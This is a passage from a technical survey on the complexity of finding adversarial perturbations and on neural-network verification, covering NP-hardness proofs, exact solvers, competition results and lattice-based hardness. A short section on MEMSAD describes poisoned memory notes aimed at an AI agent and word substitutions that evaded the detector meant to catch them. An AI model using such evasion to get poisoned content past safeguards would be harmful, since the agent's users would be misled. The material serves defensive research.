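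The difficulty therefore comes from the number of patterns. In *Reluplex* (2017), which presents an exact solver, Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network maps some input in one region bounded by linear inequalities to an output in another. The minimum-perturbation question in ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ has this form, with a ball around the original input as the first region. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in both halves of the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the reduction by Katz and colleagues needs more outputs than inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness with one hidden layer and one output.

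The number of inputs has a large effect, because most on/off patterns cannot occur when there are few inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane. With two inputs, 100 such units give 100 lines, which cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with its own pattern. With ten inputs there can be about 2 × 10¹³ regions, and with 100 inputs all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur.

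Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list all regions of a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each in about n^(hd) time. They work layer by layer, cutting each existing region along the next layer's hyperplanes. Solving one convex program per region then gives the minimum perturbation, so the problem is polynomial when the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed.

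They also prove that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, because the exponent must then grow in proportion to d even with one hidden layer. Their reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The network needs only k inputs. Each node receives a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, a sum of 6 can only come from 2 and 4. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies an edge. The network's output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2, one point for each colour and one for each pair of colours, exactly when the graph contains such a group.

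Froese and colleagues prove that, even with a single input, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's output is ever positive if there is no limit on the number of layers. This fits the earlier tent map, where k + 1 small layers turned one number into a wave with 2ᵏ teeth.

Narrow layers don't help either. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, feed the output of a network with four units per layer back into it again and again. They ask whether some starting point in one box reaches another box within T steps. The answer depends on how the question specifies T:

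| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T, written as a row of T marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that a computer can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems are provably outside P, so the result for binary T needs no unproved assumption. The proof encodes the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the digits of the network's coordinates. One coordinate permanently flags any starting point that does not encode a valid tape. Bournez and colleagues also show that, with six units per layer, the one-step question is NP-complete for smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as tanh and GELU, provided that answers may be wrong within a small tolerance.

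### One network, two directions

The same network can be easy to attack in one direction and hard in the other. Take vectors a₁, …, aₘ and let a network with one hidden layer compute

g(x) = |a₁·x| + … + |aₘ·x|

The classifier labels a point x "inside" if g(x) is at most 1 and "outside" otherwise. The inside region is convex, so an attacker who starts outside can find the nearest inside point by solving one convex program.

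An attacker who starts at the origin must find the direction in which g grows fastest to leave the region with the smallest change. For ℓ₂ changes, the attacker must choose a plus or minus sign for each vector so that the signed sum is as long as possible. If L is that length, the minimum perturbation is 1/L. There are 2ᵐ choices of signs, and finding the best one is NP-hard. The problem is also NP-hard for ℓ∞ changes. It is easy for ℓ₁ changes because g is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the ℓ₁ ball. That ball has only two corners per input coordinate, so the attacker can try them all.

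### Tree ensembles and mixtures

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether feature 3 is above 0.5, and assigns a label at the end of each branch, called a leaf. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. An attacker can easily find the nearest point of a box one coordinate at a time, so finding the minimum perturbation only requires comparing the distances to the boxes with a different label.

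Most practical tree models add up the scores of many trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that finding the minimum perturbation for such an ensemble is NP-hard, and Wang and colleagues contrast this result with nearest neighbours. The earlier reduction from 3SAT also works here. Each clause gets a small tree, which treats a variable as true if its feature is above 0.5 and scores 1 if the clause is satisfied. If the ensemble changes its label only when every tree scores 1, some input gets the new label exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Each tree needs only three tests, so the hardness comes from combining trees. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves, though many combinations include leaves that contradict one another.

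Similarly, the minimum perturbation for a single linear classifier has a closed form, but a mixture of linear classifiers is hard to attack optimally. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, study defenders who pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. The attacker looks for one perturbation, within a given radius, that fools as many of the classifiers as possible.

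Their hardness argument swaps the roles of data and classifier. If the classifiers have scores θ₁·x, …, θ_L·x and the input is 0, the attacker wants a change τ that makes as many of the products θₖ·τ as possible negative. This is equivalent to treating the θₖ as data points and finding the linear classifier τ that makes the fewest errors on them, which is known to be NP-hard. The printed formula mistakenly counts a classifier as fooled if its score is exactly zero, so leaving the input unchanged would fool all of them. Requiring a negative score fixes this.

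In this example only the direction of τ matters, since shrinking τ doesn't change any signs. The example becomes a statement about minimum perturbations if the scores are θₖ·x + 1 and the majority decides the label. The input 0 then has a positive label, and some perturbation flips it exactly when some τ makes more than half of the products θₖ·τ negative. Deciding whether such a τ exists is also NP-hard, because adding classifiers that always vote the same way can raise or lower the required share. With only ten linear classifiers the attack is easy, since the attacker can solve one convex program for each of the 1,024 subsets.

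### Yes-or-no features

Even a single linear classifier can be hard to evade at minimum cost if its features can only be present or absent. Suppose a spam filter has four such features with weights 8, 6, −4 and 1 and a constant of −5, and it flags a message when the score is positive. A message with features 1, 2 and 4 has a score of 10. The spammer can change each feature at a certain cost:

| Change | Reduction in score | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
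|---|---|---|---|
| Remove feature 1 | 8 | 5 | 1.60 |
| Remove feature 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Add feature 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Remove feature 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The smallest perturbation that reduces the score by at least 10 has size 7, and it removes feature 2 and adds feature 3. A spammer who always makes the change with the best ratio of score reduction to size removes features 1 and 2, which is a perturbation of size 9.

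This is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with given values and costs so that their total value reaches a target at the lowest total cost. Conversely, every knapsack problem gives such a filter. Its weights are the item values, all features start out present, and the constant is set so that the starting score equals the target. Finding the minimum cost is therefore NP-hard.

Both the yes-or-no features and the unequal costs are necessary for this. If every change costs the same, the spammer starts with the changes that reduce the score most. This greedy method is optimal because no other choice of the same number of changes reduces the score more, and in the example it needs two changes. If the features could take any value between 0 and 1, it would be optimal to start with the changes that have the highest ratio of score reduction to cost. The spammer would then remove feature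 1 completely and reduce feature 2 by a third, at a cost of 6.33.

Knapsack problems are among the easier NP-hard problems. Like subset sum, they can be solved in polynomial time when the weights are small whole numbers, and polynomial-time algorithms can come within 1% of the optimum for any weights. But for ReLU networks in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum perturbation even to within an exponentially large factor, unless P = NP.

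With other classifiers, the minimum perturbation can be hard to find for yes-or-no features even when all changes count equally. Barceló and colleagues prove that for nearest-neighbour classifiers on such features, deciding whether a given number of changes is enough to change the label is NP-complete. The attacker still has one linear inequality for each stored point with the original label, but must now satisfy them all with whole numbers.

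### Provably minimal changes by graph search

An attacker can still find minimal changes in many such cases. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) treat every possible version of an input as a node in a graph and every allowed change as a weighted edge. The minimum perturbation is the path with the lowest total weight to a node with another label. They search for it with A*, a standard algorithm that always continues from the node with the lowest sum of the weight so far and an estimate of the remaining weight. If the estimate is never too high, the first node with another label that A* selects gives a minimum perturbation.

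For a linear classifier, the closed form for continuous changes gives such an estimate. In the spam example, no change reduces the score by more than 1.6 per unit of cost, so reducing it by 10 costs at least 6.25. After removing feature 1, the estimated total is still 6.25, so A* explores this option first, but completing it costs at least 8. The option of removing feature 2 has an estimated total of 6.5 and leads to the solution that costs 7. A* stops once every remaining option has an estimate above 7.

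Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts with an accuracy of 88%. The detector sorted numerical features, such as the number of replies, into 20 ranges, and each change moved one feature to a neighbouring range. For the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots, evading it took an average of 2.2 changes, and making it at least 75% confident that the account was human took an average of 3.9. The true minimum was up to 26 times the estimate obtained by treating the features as continuous, so that approximation can make a classifier look much less robust than it is.

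A* explored up to 32 times fewer nodes than a search without estimates. Multiplying the estimates by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster still. With the multiplied estimates, the perturbation is only guaranteed to be at most five times the minimum, but every evasion found was minimal.

To show why the estimates are needed, Kulynych and colleagues describe an account with two features, each of which can move up or down by at most 30 steps, and bound the size of its graph by 4³⁰ nodes. But that bound counts different routes to the same version of the account separately, and there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct versions, which a computer can check almost instantly. The number of versions becomes unmanageable when there are many features, just as the number of regions of a shallow ReLU network does with many inputs.

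The following table lists the complexity of finding the minimum perturbation for each class. "Any" norm means ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞.

| Classifier | Inputs | Norm or cost | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | continuous | any | closed form |
| Linear | yes/no | equal costs | polynomial (sorting) |
| Linear | yes/no | unequal costs | NP-hard, but easy to approximate |
| One nearest neighbour, ℓ₂ distance | continuous | any | polynomial |
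| k nearest neighbours, ℓ₂ distance | continuous | ℓ₂ | polynomial for fixed k, otherwise NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbour | yes/no | number of changes | NP-hard |
| Nearest prototype, ℓ₁ distance | continuous | ℓ∞ | polynomial |
| Nearest prototype, ℓ₁ distance | continuous | ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ | NP-hard |
| Nearest prototype, ℓ∞ distance | continuous | any | NP-hard |
| Single decision tree | continuous | any | polynomial |
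| Tree ensemble | continuous | any | NP-hard |
| Majority vote of linear classifiers | continuous | any | polynomial for a fixed number of classifiers, otherwise NP-hard |
| ReLU network, fixed numbers of inputs and layers | continuous | any | polynomial |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer, many inputs | continuous | any | NP-hard |
| ReLU network, one input, many layers | continuous | any | NP-hard |
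| Lattice classifier | continuous | any | NP-hard |

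## Practical attacks and exact solvers compared with the worst case

Finding the minimum perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, tree ensembles and several other classifiers. This hardness would make a particular classifier safe only if an attacker needed the minimum and the classifier were one of the hard cases. In experiments, attackers have done well without finding the minimum. Exact solvers have solved most of the problems researchers have given them, though they still fail on some quite small networks.

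### A perturbation within the budget is enough

An attacker usually has a budget, the largest change that will go unnoticed, and can use any perturbation within it that evades the classifier. Suppose the budget for an image is 8 brightness levels per pixel and the minimum perturbation is 3. An attack that finds a perturbation of 6 levels still succeeds, even though that is twice the minimum.

An attack that always comes within a factor of 2 of the minimum succeeds on every image whose minimum is 4 levels or less. If the minimum is between 5 and 8 levels, the attack may fail where an exact attack would succeed, and if it is above 8, no attack can succeed within the 8-level limit.

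In the worst case, however, a perturbation budget doesn't make the attacker's problem easy, because the decision and gap versions of the minimum-perturbation problem are also NP-hard. Whether approximate attacks are good enough in practice therefore depends on how close they come to the minimum on networks trained on real data.

### How close heuristic attacks come to the minimum

A heuristic attack searches quickly for a perturbation but is not guaranteed to find the smallest one, or any at all. Measuring its error requires an exact solver, which returns the true minimum if it finishes, so the comparison is limited to small networks.

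Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, trained 18 ReLU networks with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, half on MNIST digits and half on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Some networks had ordinary training, some had adversarial training (on attacked images), and some had adversarial training with pruning. For each of 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks, one of which only added random noise, and kept the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changed the label. They then computed the true minimum with the exact solver MIPVerify.

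| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the minimum, slower attack settings | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Average excess over the minimum, faster attack settings | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Cases where the slower attacks were within one brightness level of the minimum | 80% | 98% |
| Cases left out because the solver did not prove a minimum | 12% | 16% |

The attacks came close to the minimum, and their excess was consistent enough to be largely corrected for. A straight line fitted to the results predicted the true minimum from the attack's result with an average R² of at least 0.99. With the faster settings, the attacks also took far less computation. They ran in about eight hours on one machine with a six-core processor and a consumer graphics card, while the slower attacks and the exact solver together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or more than five years on a single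 core.

The averages leave out the cases that the solver couldn't finish, and these may be the ones where attacks do worst. For one CIFAR-10 network with 11,330 parameters, the solver proved a minimum for only 56% of the images. The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how often the solver finishes. Of two MNIST networks with ordinary training, it finished 95% of the cases for the one with 79,510 parameters but only 75% for the one with 2,674. The larger network has 100 ReLU units and the smaller one has 256, but the number of units doesn't explain all the differences either.

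Marro and Lombardi also chose their networks after spending about four months looking for architectures that were reasonably accurate and on which MIPVerify would finish. The resulting CIFAR-10 networks still classified only 48% to 56% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. The only similar comparison they knew of, by Carlini and colleagues in 2017, tested one attack on 90 MNIST images, using a network with about 20,000 parameters.

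For large networks, the gap between the smallest perturbation found by known attacks and the true minimum is mostly unknown. This matters to someone measuring robustness, but less to an attacker, who can check directly whether a perturbation is within the budget and changes the label.

### Evading the text detector

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) calls optimal evasion of its text detector NP-hard. In the paper's tests, simple word substitutions still evaded the detector in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of attack, with an average of about four to five changes per note. The agent retrieved the altered notes as often as the originals.

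These rates probably overstate what the substitutions achieved, because the detector was already weak. Under its ordinary calibration, it caught none of the unaltered notes from one type of attack, 20% from another and 40% from a third. With a different calibration it caught all the notes from the first type, but Gowda does not say which calibration the evasion tests used. The substitutions lowered the similarity to the request by only 0.01 to 0.02, which can help only notes that were already near or below the threshold. Gowda also reports that the detector's formal guarantee still covered the attack with the 80% evasion rate after the substitutions, which is hard to reconcile with that rate.

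A second version of the detector also compares sequences of letters, which synonyms change. It caught 40% of the altered notes from one type of attack, while the original caught none. A defender can therefore make evasion harder by changing what the detector measures, whether or not finding the best evasion is NP-hard.

### How exact solvers work

MIPVerify treats the search for the minimum as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of a ReLU network is linear already, so only the units need special treatment. Suppose the input z of a unit can range from a negative number L to a positive number U. The program describes the unit's output y with a switch variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

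y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ Ua,  y ≤ z − L(1 − a)

The constraints force y to equal z when a = 1 (the unit is on) and 0 when a = 0 (the unit is off). A unit whose input can't change sign within the permitted range doesn't need the variable a. The solver then looks for the smallest perturbation that raises another label's score to that of the current label.

Branch and bound is a way to avoid trying most of the on–off patterns. The solver first relaxes the problem by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is fast to solve but permits outputs that the real network can't produce. If none of the permitted outputs changes the label, none of the real network's outputs does either, and the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a switch, makes one subproblem with it on and another with it off, and repeats the process for each.

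For example, consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the score

0.6 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5)

The label changes if the score becomes negative, but the true minimum of the score is 0.1, so the label never changes. At x = 0.5, the first unit's true output is 0.5, but the relaxation allows anything up to (x + 1)/2, which is 0.75. The relaxed score therefore falls to −0.15, and the test is inconclusive.

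The solver now splits on the first unit. If the unit is off, x is at most 0 and the score is 0.6. If the unit is on, its output is exactly x and the score is at least 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

In a larger network, the number of subproblems can still double with every unit the solver has to split, so branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case. In practice, the running time depends on how soon the bounds settle each branch. The leading solvers usually pass linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer instead of solving a linear program at every step. This gives looser bounds but runs well on graphics processors.

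### What solvers handle in the verification competitions

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared these solvers. Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a statement about the outputs and a time limit. The solver must prove the statement or find an input that violates it. When the region is a ball around an image, the task is the decision version of the minimum-perturbation problem.

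Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven solvers and 25 sets of tasks. One of the sets used VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The following year's report, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers 13 solvers and 3,373 tasks in the main track. The networks ranged widely in size:

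| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 |
| VGG-16 | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the track's 3,373 tasks, or 94%. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108. α,β-CROWN left 209 tasks unsolved, so it solved at least 191 of the 400 tasks on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers, which have millions of parameters. The 18 tasks on VGG-16 could all be among those it left unsolved.

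Solvers have also become much faster. When Katz and colleagues introduced the collision-avoidance tasks, some took days and others never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

One entry, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It follows the gradient to look for a violation, then tries to prove the statement using bounds without branching.

| | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
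| Violations found | 1,182 | 1,007 |
| Statements proved | 1,982 | 544 |
| Incorrect results | 1 | 14 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On these tasks, a plain gradient search could usually find a violation if any solver could. Proving that none existed was harder, which is a problem for the defender.

The networks in the competition are not a representative sample of those in use, because the people who propose a set of tasks choose the networks and time limits with the solvers in mind. The vision transformer tasks use shallow, narrow networks that classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. They also exclude images on which an attack succeeded or a simple method gave a proof, and allow changes of only 1/255 of the brightness range. The 94% therefore doesn't carry over to large commercial models.

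Some small networks remain hard to verify even when trained to be easy to certify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) ended with neither an attack nor a proof. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the classifiers. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, widening the network raised the share from 6.6% to 14.3% when the permitted change was 2/255, but made no difference when it was 8/255.

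One set of tasks shows that a network can become harder for solvers to analyse without becoming more robust. The tasks use ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more units that can switch between on and off. Because the function is unchanged, the minimum perturbation at every input stays the same. An owner could use such a tool to make a classifier harder to certify without making it harder to fool.

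The 2026 competition included networks of the kind used in NP-hardness proofs. One set encoded 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer. These networks were meant to expose bugs, since their correct answers were known in advance. They may not have been hard to solve, because small instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

### Stress tests with known answers

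For most competition tasks, nobody knows the correct answer independently of the solvers. To address this, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues built 225 tasks for which a mathematical argument shows that the label can't change (*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, May 2026).

Some of these tasks use pairs of ReLU units. If one unit has the input w·x + 0.1 and the other has −w·x + 0.1, the two inputs always sum to 0.2, so at least one unit is on. The network takes the larger output in each pair and uses the smallest of these values as its score for the correct label. All other scores are 0, so the correct label always wins. A solver that relaxes each unit separately loses the connection between the two units in a pair and may have to split many units to recover it.

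In other tasks, a mixed-integer program first computes the exact minimum perturbation and the permitted radius is then set slightly below it. A third group uses deep networks in which every layer shrinks the effect of a change. Troxell and colleagues gave five solvers ten minutes per task on a server without a graphics processor:

| Solver | All tasks (225) | Paired units (14) | Radius just below the minimum (31) | Shrinking layers (50) |
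|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 13 | 19 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 6 | 27 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 14 | 19 | 50 |
| Marabou | 122 | 2 | 19 | 50 |
| nnenum | 105 | not supported | 24 | 50 |

The totals differ partly because some solvers don't support certain types of network. But the solvers also differed greatly on tasks they could all read. PyRAT proved all 14 paired-unit tasks in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou proved two and ran out of time on most of the others. These tasks were hard for Marabou's method but not for PyRAT's, so a timeout is weak evidence that a problem is intrinsically hard and no evidence that a classifier is unsafe.

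The solvers did less well on two older sets of trained image classifiers. With a six-minute limit, they solved 35 to 47 of 90 tasks in one set and 3 to 20 of 30 in the other. Even α,β-CROWN solved only about half of each, so its 94% in the competition depends on the choice of tasks, the time limits and the hardware.

Troxell and colleagues also looked for features that predict timeouts. The share of units that can switch had little effect when the classifier's scores depended on only a few directions in input space. In one of the older sets, at least three of the five solvers failed on each of seven tasks in which the scores were sensitive to more than 1,000 directions. This fits the theoretical result that the minimum perturbation of a shallow ReLU network is easy to compute when the number of inputs is small.

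Several solvers wrongly reported that robust networks were not robust, for example when the permitted radius was 99.9% of the exact minimum. Most of these errors came from numerical tolerances. In a separate test with radii slightly above the minimum, where the label can change, one popular solver wrongly reported robustness. This kind of error is more dangerous because it produces a false certificate. It was caused by a bug in how the solver handled alternative conditions on the output, which its developers have since fixed.

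### Random noise does not remove the hard cases

Some hard networks are rare cases that any small disturbance would destroy. The networks built from subset sum, for example, need weights with many exact digits, and a little noise would erase all but the first few. If every hard network were this fragile, exact verification would be fast on almost any network with slightly noisy weights, which might explain why solvers succeed on many trained networks.

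A similar explanation works for the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It takes exponential time on some specially built problems but is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this with smoothed analysis, which adds slight random noise to a problem's numbers and averages the running time over the noise. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial even for the worst choice of original problem.

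In July, Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that ReLU networks have no such guarantee if, as most theorists believe, NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small probability of error. An adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Under this assumption, no exact solver has polynomial average running time for every network the adversary could choose. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which no unit has more than three inputs.

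The proof starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian builds a network that takes inputs from 0 to 1 and has four ReLU units per clause. The network's maximum output is exactly one third of the maximum number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. As in Wurm's construction, rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

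For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the largest output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. A threshold of 1,900 leaves a margin of 100 on either side. The network has up to about 84,000 weights and biases, and noise on all of them changes the output. Soltanalian's bound on this change, which applies to all inputs at once, averages about 54. The bound is a sum of many independent contributions, so it rarely rises much above its average. The noise therefore almost never moves the largest output across the threshold.

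Both the margin and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, so the same noise level works for formulas of every size. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). Anyone with a fast solver for noisy networks could then distinguish the two kinds of formula by building the network, adding the noise and running the solver.

The proof needs Håstad's theorem because the best assignment in an ordinary unsatisfiable formula may violate only one clause, which lowers the largest output by just one third however long the formula is. The noise from thousands of weights would hide such a small difference. In simulations, Soltanalian compared the two cases as the network grew by a factor of 128. The noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed close to 0.0011 with a proportional margin, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085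 with a single violated clause.

The theorem also applies to minimum perturbations. If the label depends on whether the output exceeds the threshold, the solver must decide whether the minimum ℓ∞ perturbation at (½, …, ½) is at most ½, as in the earlier reduction from 3SAT.

The theorem is still a worst-case result, because an adversary designs the network to encode a difficult formula and the random noise is too weak to erase that design. Soltanalian points out that the theorem doesn't predict how long solvers take on trained networks. It also doesn't rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs, few units that can switch, a special architecture, or large margins that result from training. Showing that randomly drawn networks are hard to attack requires an assumption about random instances, such as those that cryptographers make about lattices.

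## Hardness on random instances: lattice assumptions and hidden trapdoors

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem has hard instances, but this gives no method for producing them. Cryptographers need a hard instance for every new key, so they assume that certain problems are hard on random instances. Several of the best-studied candidates are lattice problems. Under such assumptions, researchers have built tasks on which no efficient learner can find a robust classifier, and classifiers that have adversarial perturbations no efficient attacker can find.

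### Why cryptographers do not rely on NP-hardness

An encryption scheme is safe only if an eavesdropper fails on almost every key that the key generator draws. A problem whose hard instances are rare is therefore useless for encryption, even if it is NP-hard. Merkle and Hellman published an encryption scheme based on subset sum in 1978, and Shamir broke it a few years later by exploiting a special structure that made its instances easy to solve.

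The owner of a key must also be able to decrypt, so the generator has to produce each hard instance together with its solution. This requires at least a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist.

The partition problem, which came up earlier with nearest-prototype classifiers, shows how little we can infer about random instances from NP-hardness. In its optimisation version, the goal is to split a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. Karmarkar and Karp's method repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which amounts to putting them in opposite groups. Starting from 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the list becomes 6, 5, 4, 1, then 4, 1, 1, then 3, 1, and finally 2. The method therefore ends with a difference of 2, although a difference of 0 is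 possible because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4.

For a million random numbers, the best split typically leaves a difference of about 2^(−1,000,000), while Karmarkar and Karp's fast method gets to about 2^(−400), ignoring constants in the exponents. The NP-hardness of partition leaves open whether a better fast method exists for random numbers. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that if the best known algorithms for approximating shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices are close to optimal, no fast method gets much below 2^(−8,000).

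### Learning with errors and short integer solutions

Learning with errors (LWE) is a random version of the closest vector problem. It uses a random matrix A with n rows and m columns, where m is larger than n, and a secret row s of n numbers. All arithmetic is modulo a number q. The task is to find s from A and sA + e, where e is a row of m small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. The decision version asks for a way to tell sA + e from a row of m random numbers, given A.

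With q = 97, A = (12, 45, 70, 40) and the single secret number 20, the products are 240, 900, 1,400 and 800, which leave remainders of 46, 27, 42 and 24 when divided by 97. Adding errors of 1, −2, 0 and 2 gives 47, 25, 42 and 26. An eavesdropper can try all 97 possible values of one secret number, but 1,000 secret numbers have 97¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

The rows sA for all possible s, together with all rows that differ from them by multiples of q, form a lattice in m dimensions. Solving LWE therefore means finding the lattice point near a given target, as in CVP, except that the lattice is random and the target is guaranteed to be unusually close to it.

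The short integer solution problem (SIS) uses the same kind of matrix. The task is to find a column x of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that Ax = 0 modulo q. In the example, x = (1, 1, 0, 1) is a solution because 12 + 45 + 40 = 97. Linear algebra quickly gives solutions with large entries, but short ones seem hard to find when A has many rows. In 1996, Ajtai used this to build a function that compresses x to Ax. The difference between any two short inputs with the same output is a short solution.

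A short solution also breaks LWE. If Ax = 0, then (sA + e)x = ex, so the secret s cancels and only a sum of small errors remains. In the example, the first, second and fourth noisy numbers are 47, 25 and 26, which add up to 98, or 1 modulo 97, whereas random numbers could give any remainder. Someone who knows a few short solutions can therefore use them as a trapdoor.

### From arbitrary lattices to random matrices

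Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve SIS for random matrices can also approximate certain problems in every lattice. Regev later proved a similar result for LWE. Most other problems in cryptography lack such reductions from the worst case to the average case.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan apply the same method to a version of SIS where A has random real entries. The task is to find a column x of +1s and −1s that makes every entry of Ax close to 0. When A has only one row, this is the problem of partitioning a list of numbers.

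Suppose someone has a fast solver for this random problem and wants short vectors in a particular lattice with basis B. They draw m points from a Gaussian distribution, write each point in terms of the basis, and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients. If the Gaussian is wide enough, these fractions are almost uniformly distributed, whatever the lattice is. If the lattice is the multiples of 10, for example, a standard deviation of 10 makes the fractions uniform to within one part in 100 million. They then arrange the fractions into a random matrix A and give it to the solver.

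The solver returns signs x for which Ax is a vector e with very small entries. The sum of the Gaussian points with these signs differs from a lattice point by Be, so subtracting Be gives a lattice vector. The length of the sum depends on the width of the Gaussian, not on the basis, and Be is much shorter than the basis vectors because e is small. If the basis vectors are long, the new lattice vector is shorter than they are. Repeating this gradually shortens the basis vectors.

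The result is within some fixed power of n of the shortest possible, where n is the dimension of the lattice. The approximation factors in the known reductions are above √n, and the NP-hardness results don't cover factors that large. Lattice cryptography therefore has to assume separately that no fast algorithm approximates lattice problems within polynomial factors in the worst case. This assumption could be false even if P ≠ NP. The main evidence for it is that decades of work have not produced a better trade-off than the one Vafa and Vaikuntanathan describe, in which about 2ᵏ steps give an approximation factor of about 2^(n/k). Reaching a polynomial factor this way takes nearly exponential time.

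### Telling lattice points from shifted ones

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) turn LWE into a classification task. Inputs labeled 0 are random lattice points sA, and inputs labeled 1 are lattice points with q/2 added to every coordinate. With enough examples, a learner can find the lattice by linear algebra and then classify unaltered inputs correctly.

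A trapdoor makes robust classification possible as well. It is a matrix T of 0s and 1s with AT = 0 modulo q, so each of its columns is a solution to SIS. The robust classifier multiplies the input by T and answers 0 if all the results lie between −q/4 and q/4. In the example with q = 97, the solution (1, 1, 0, 1) can serve as the only column of T, and the limit is about 24:

| Input | Entries | Sum of first, second and fourth, modulo 97 |
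|---|---|---|
| Lattice point | 46, 27, 42, 24 | 0 |
| Lattice point with errors | 47, 25, 42, 26 | 1 |
| Shifted by 48 | 94, 75, 90, 72 | 47 |
| Shifted by 48, with errors | 95, 73, 90, 74 | 48 |

This works because the column has an odd number of 1s. With two 1s, the shifts would add up to 96, which is −1 modulo 97, so the two labels would look alike. The printed proof omits this point, but the designer only has to check that at least one column of T has an odd number of 1s.

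The trapdoor classifier tolerates any change of up to q/(4m) per coordinate. With n = 1,000 secret numbers, q = 10⁹ and m is about 31,900, so the classifier withstands changes of up to about 7,800 in every coordinate. An attacker can defeat everyone without the trapdoor with much smaller changes, by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1,000. The noise turns a lattice point into an LWE instance, which no efficient algorithm can tell from random numbers. Random numbers shifted by q/2 are still random, so the noisy shifted points look random too. Any classifier that an efficient learner can find is therefore right only about half the time.

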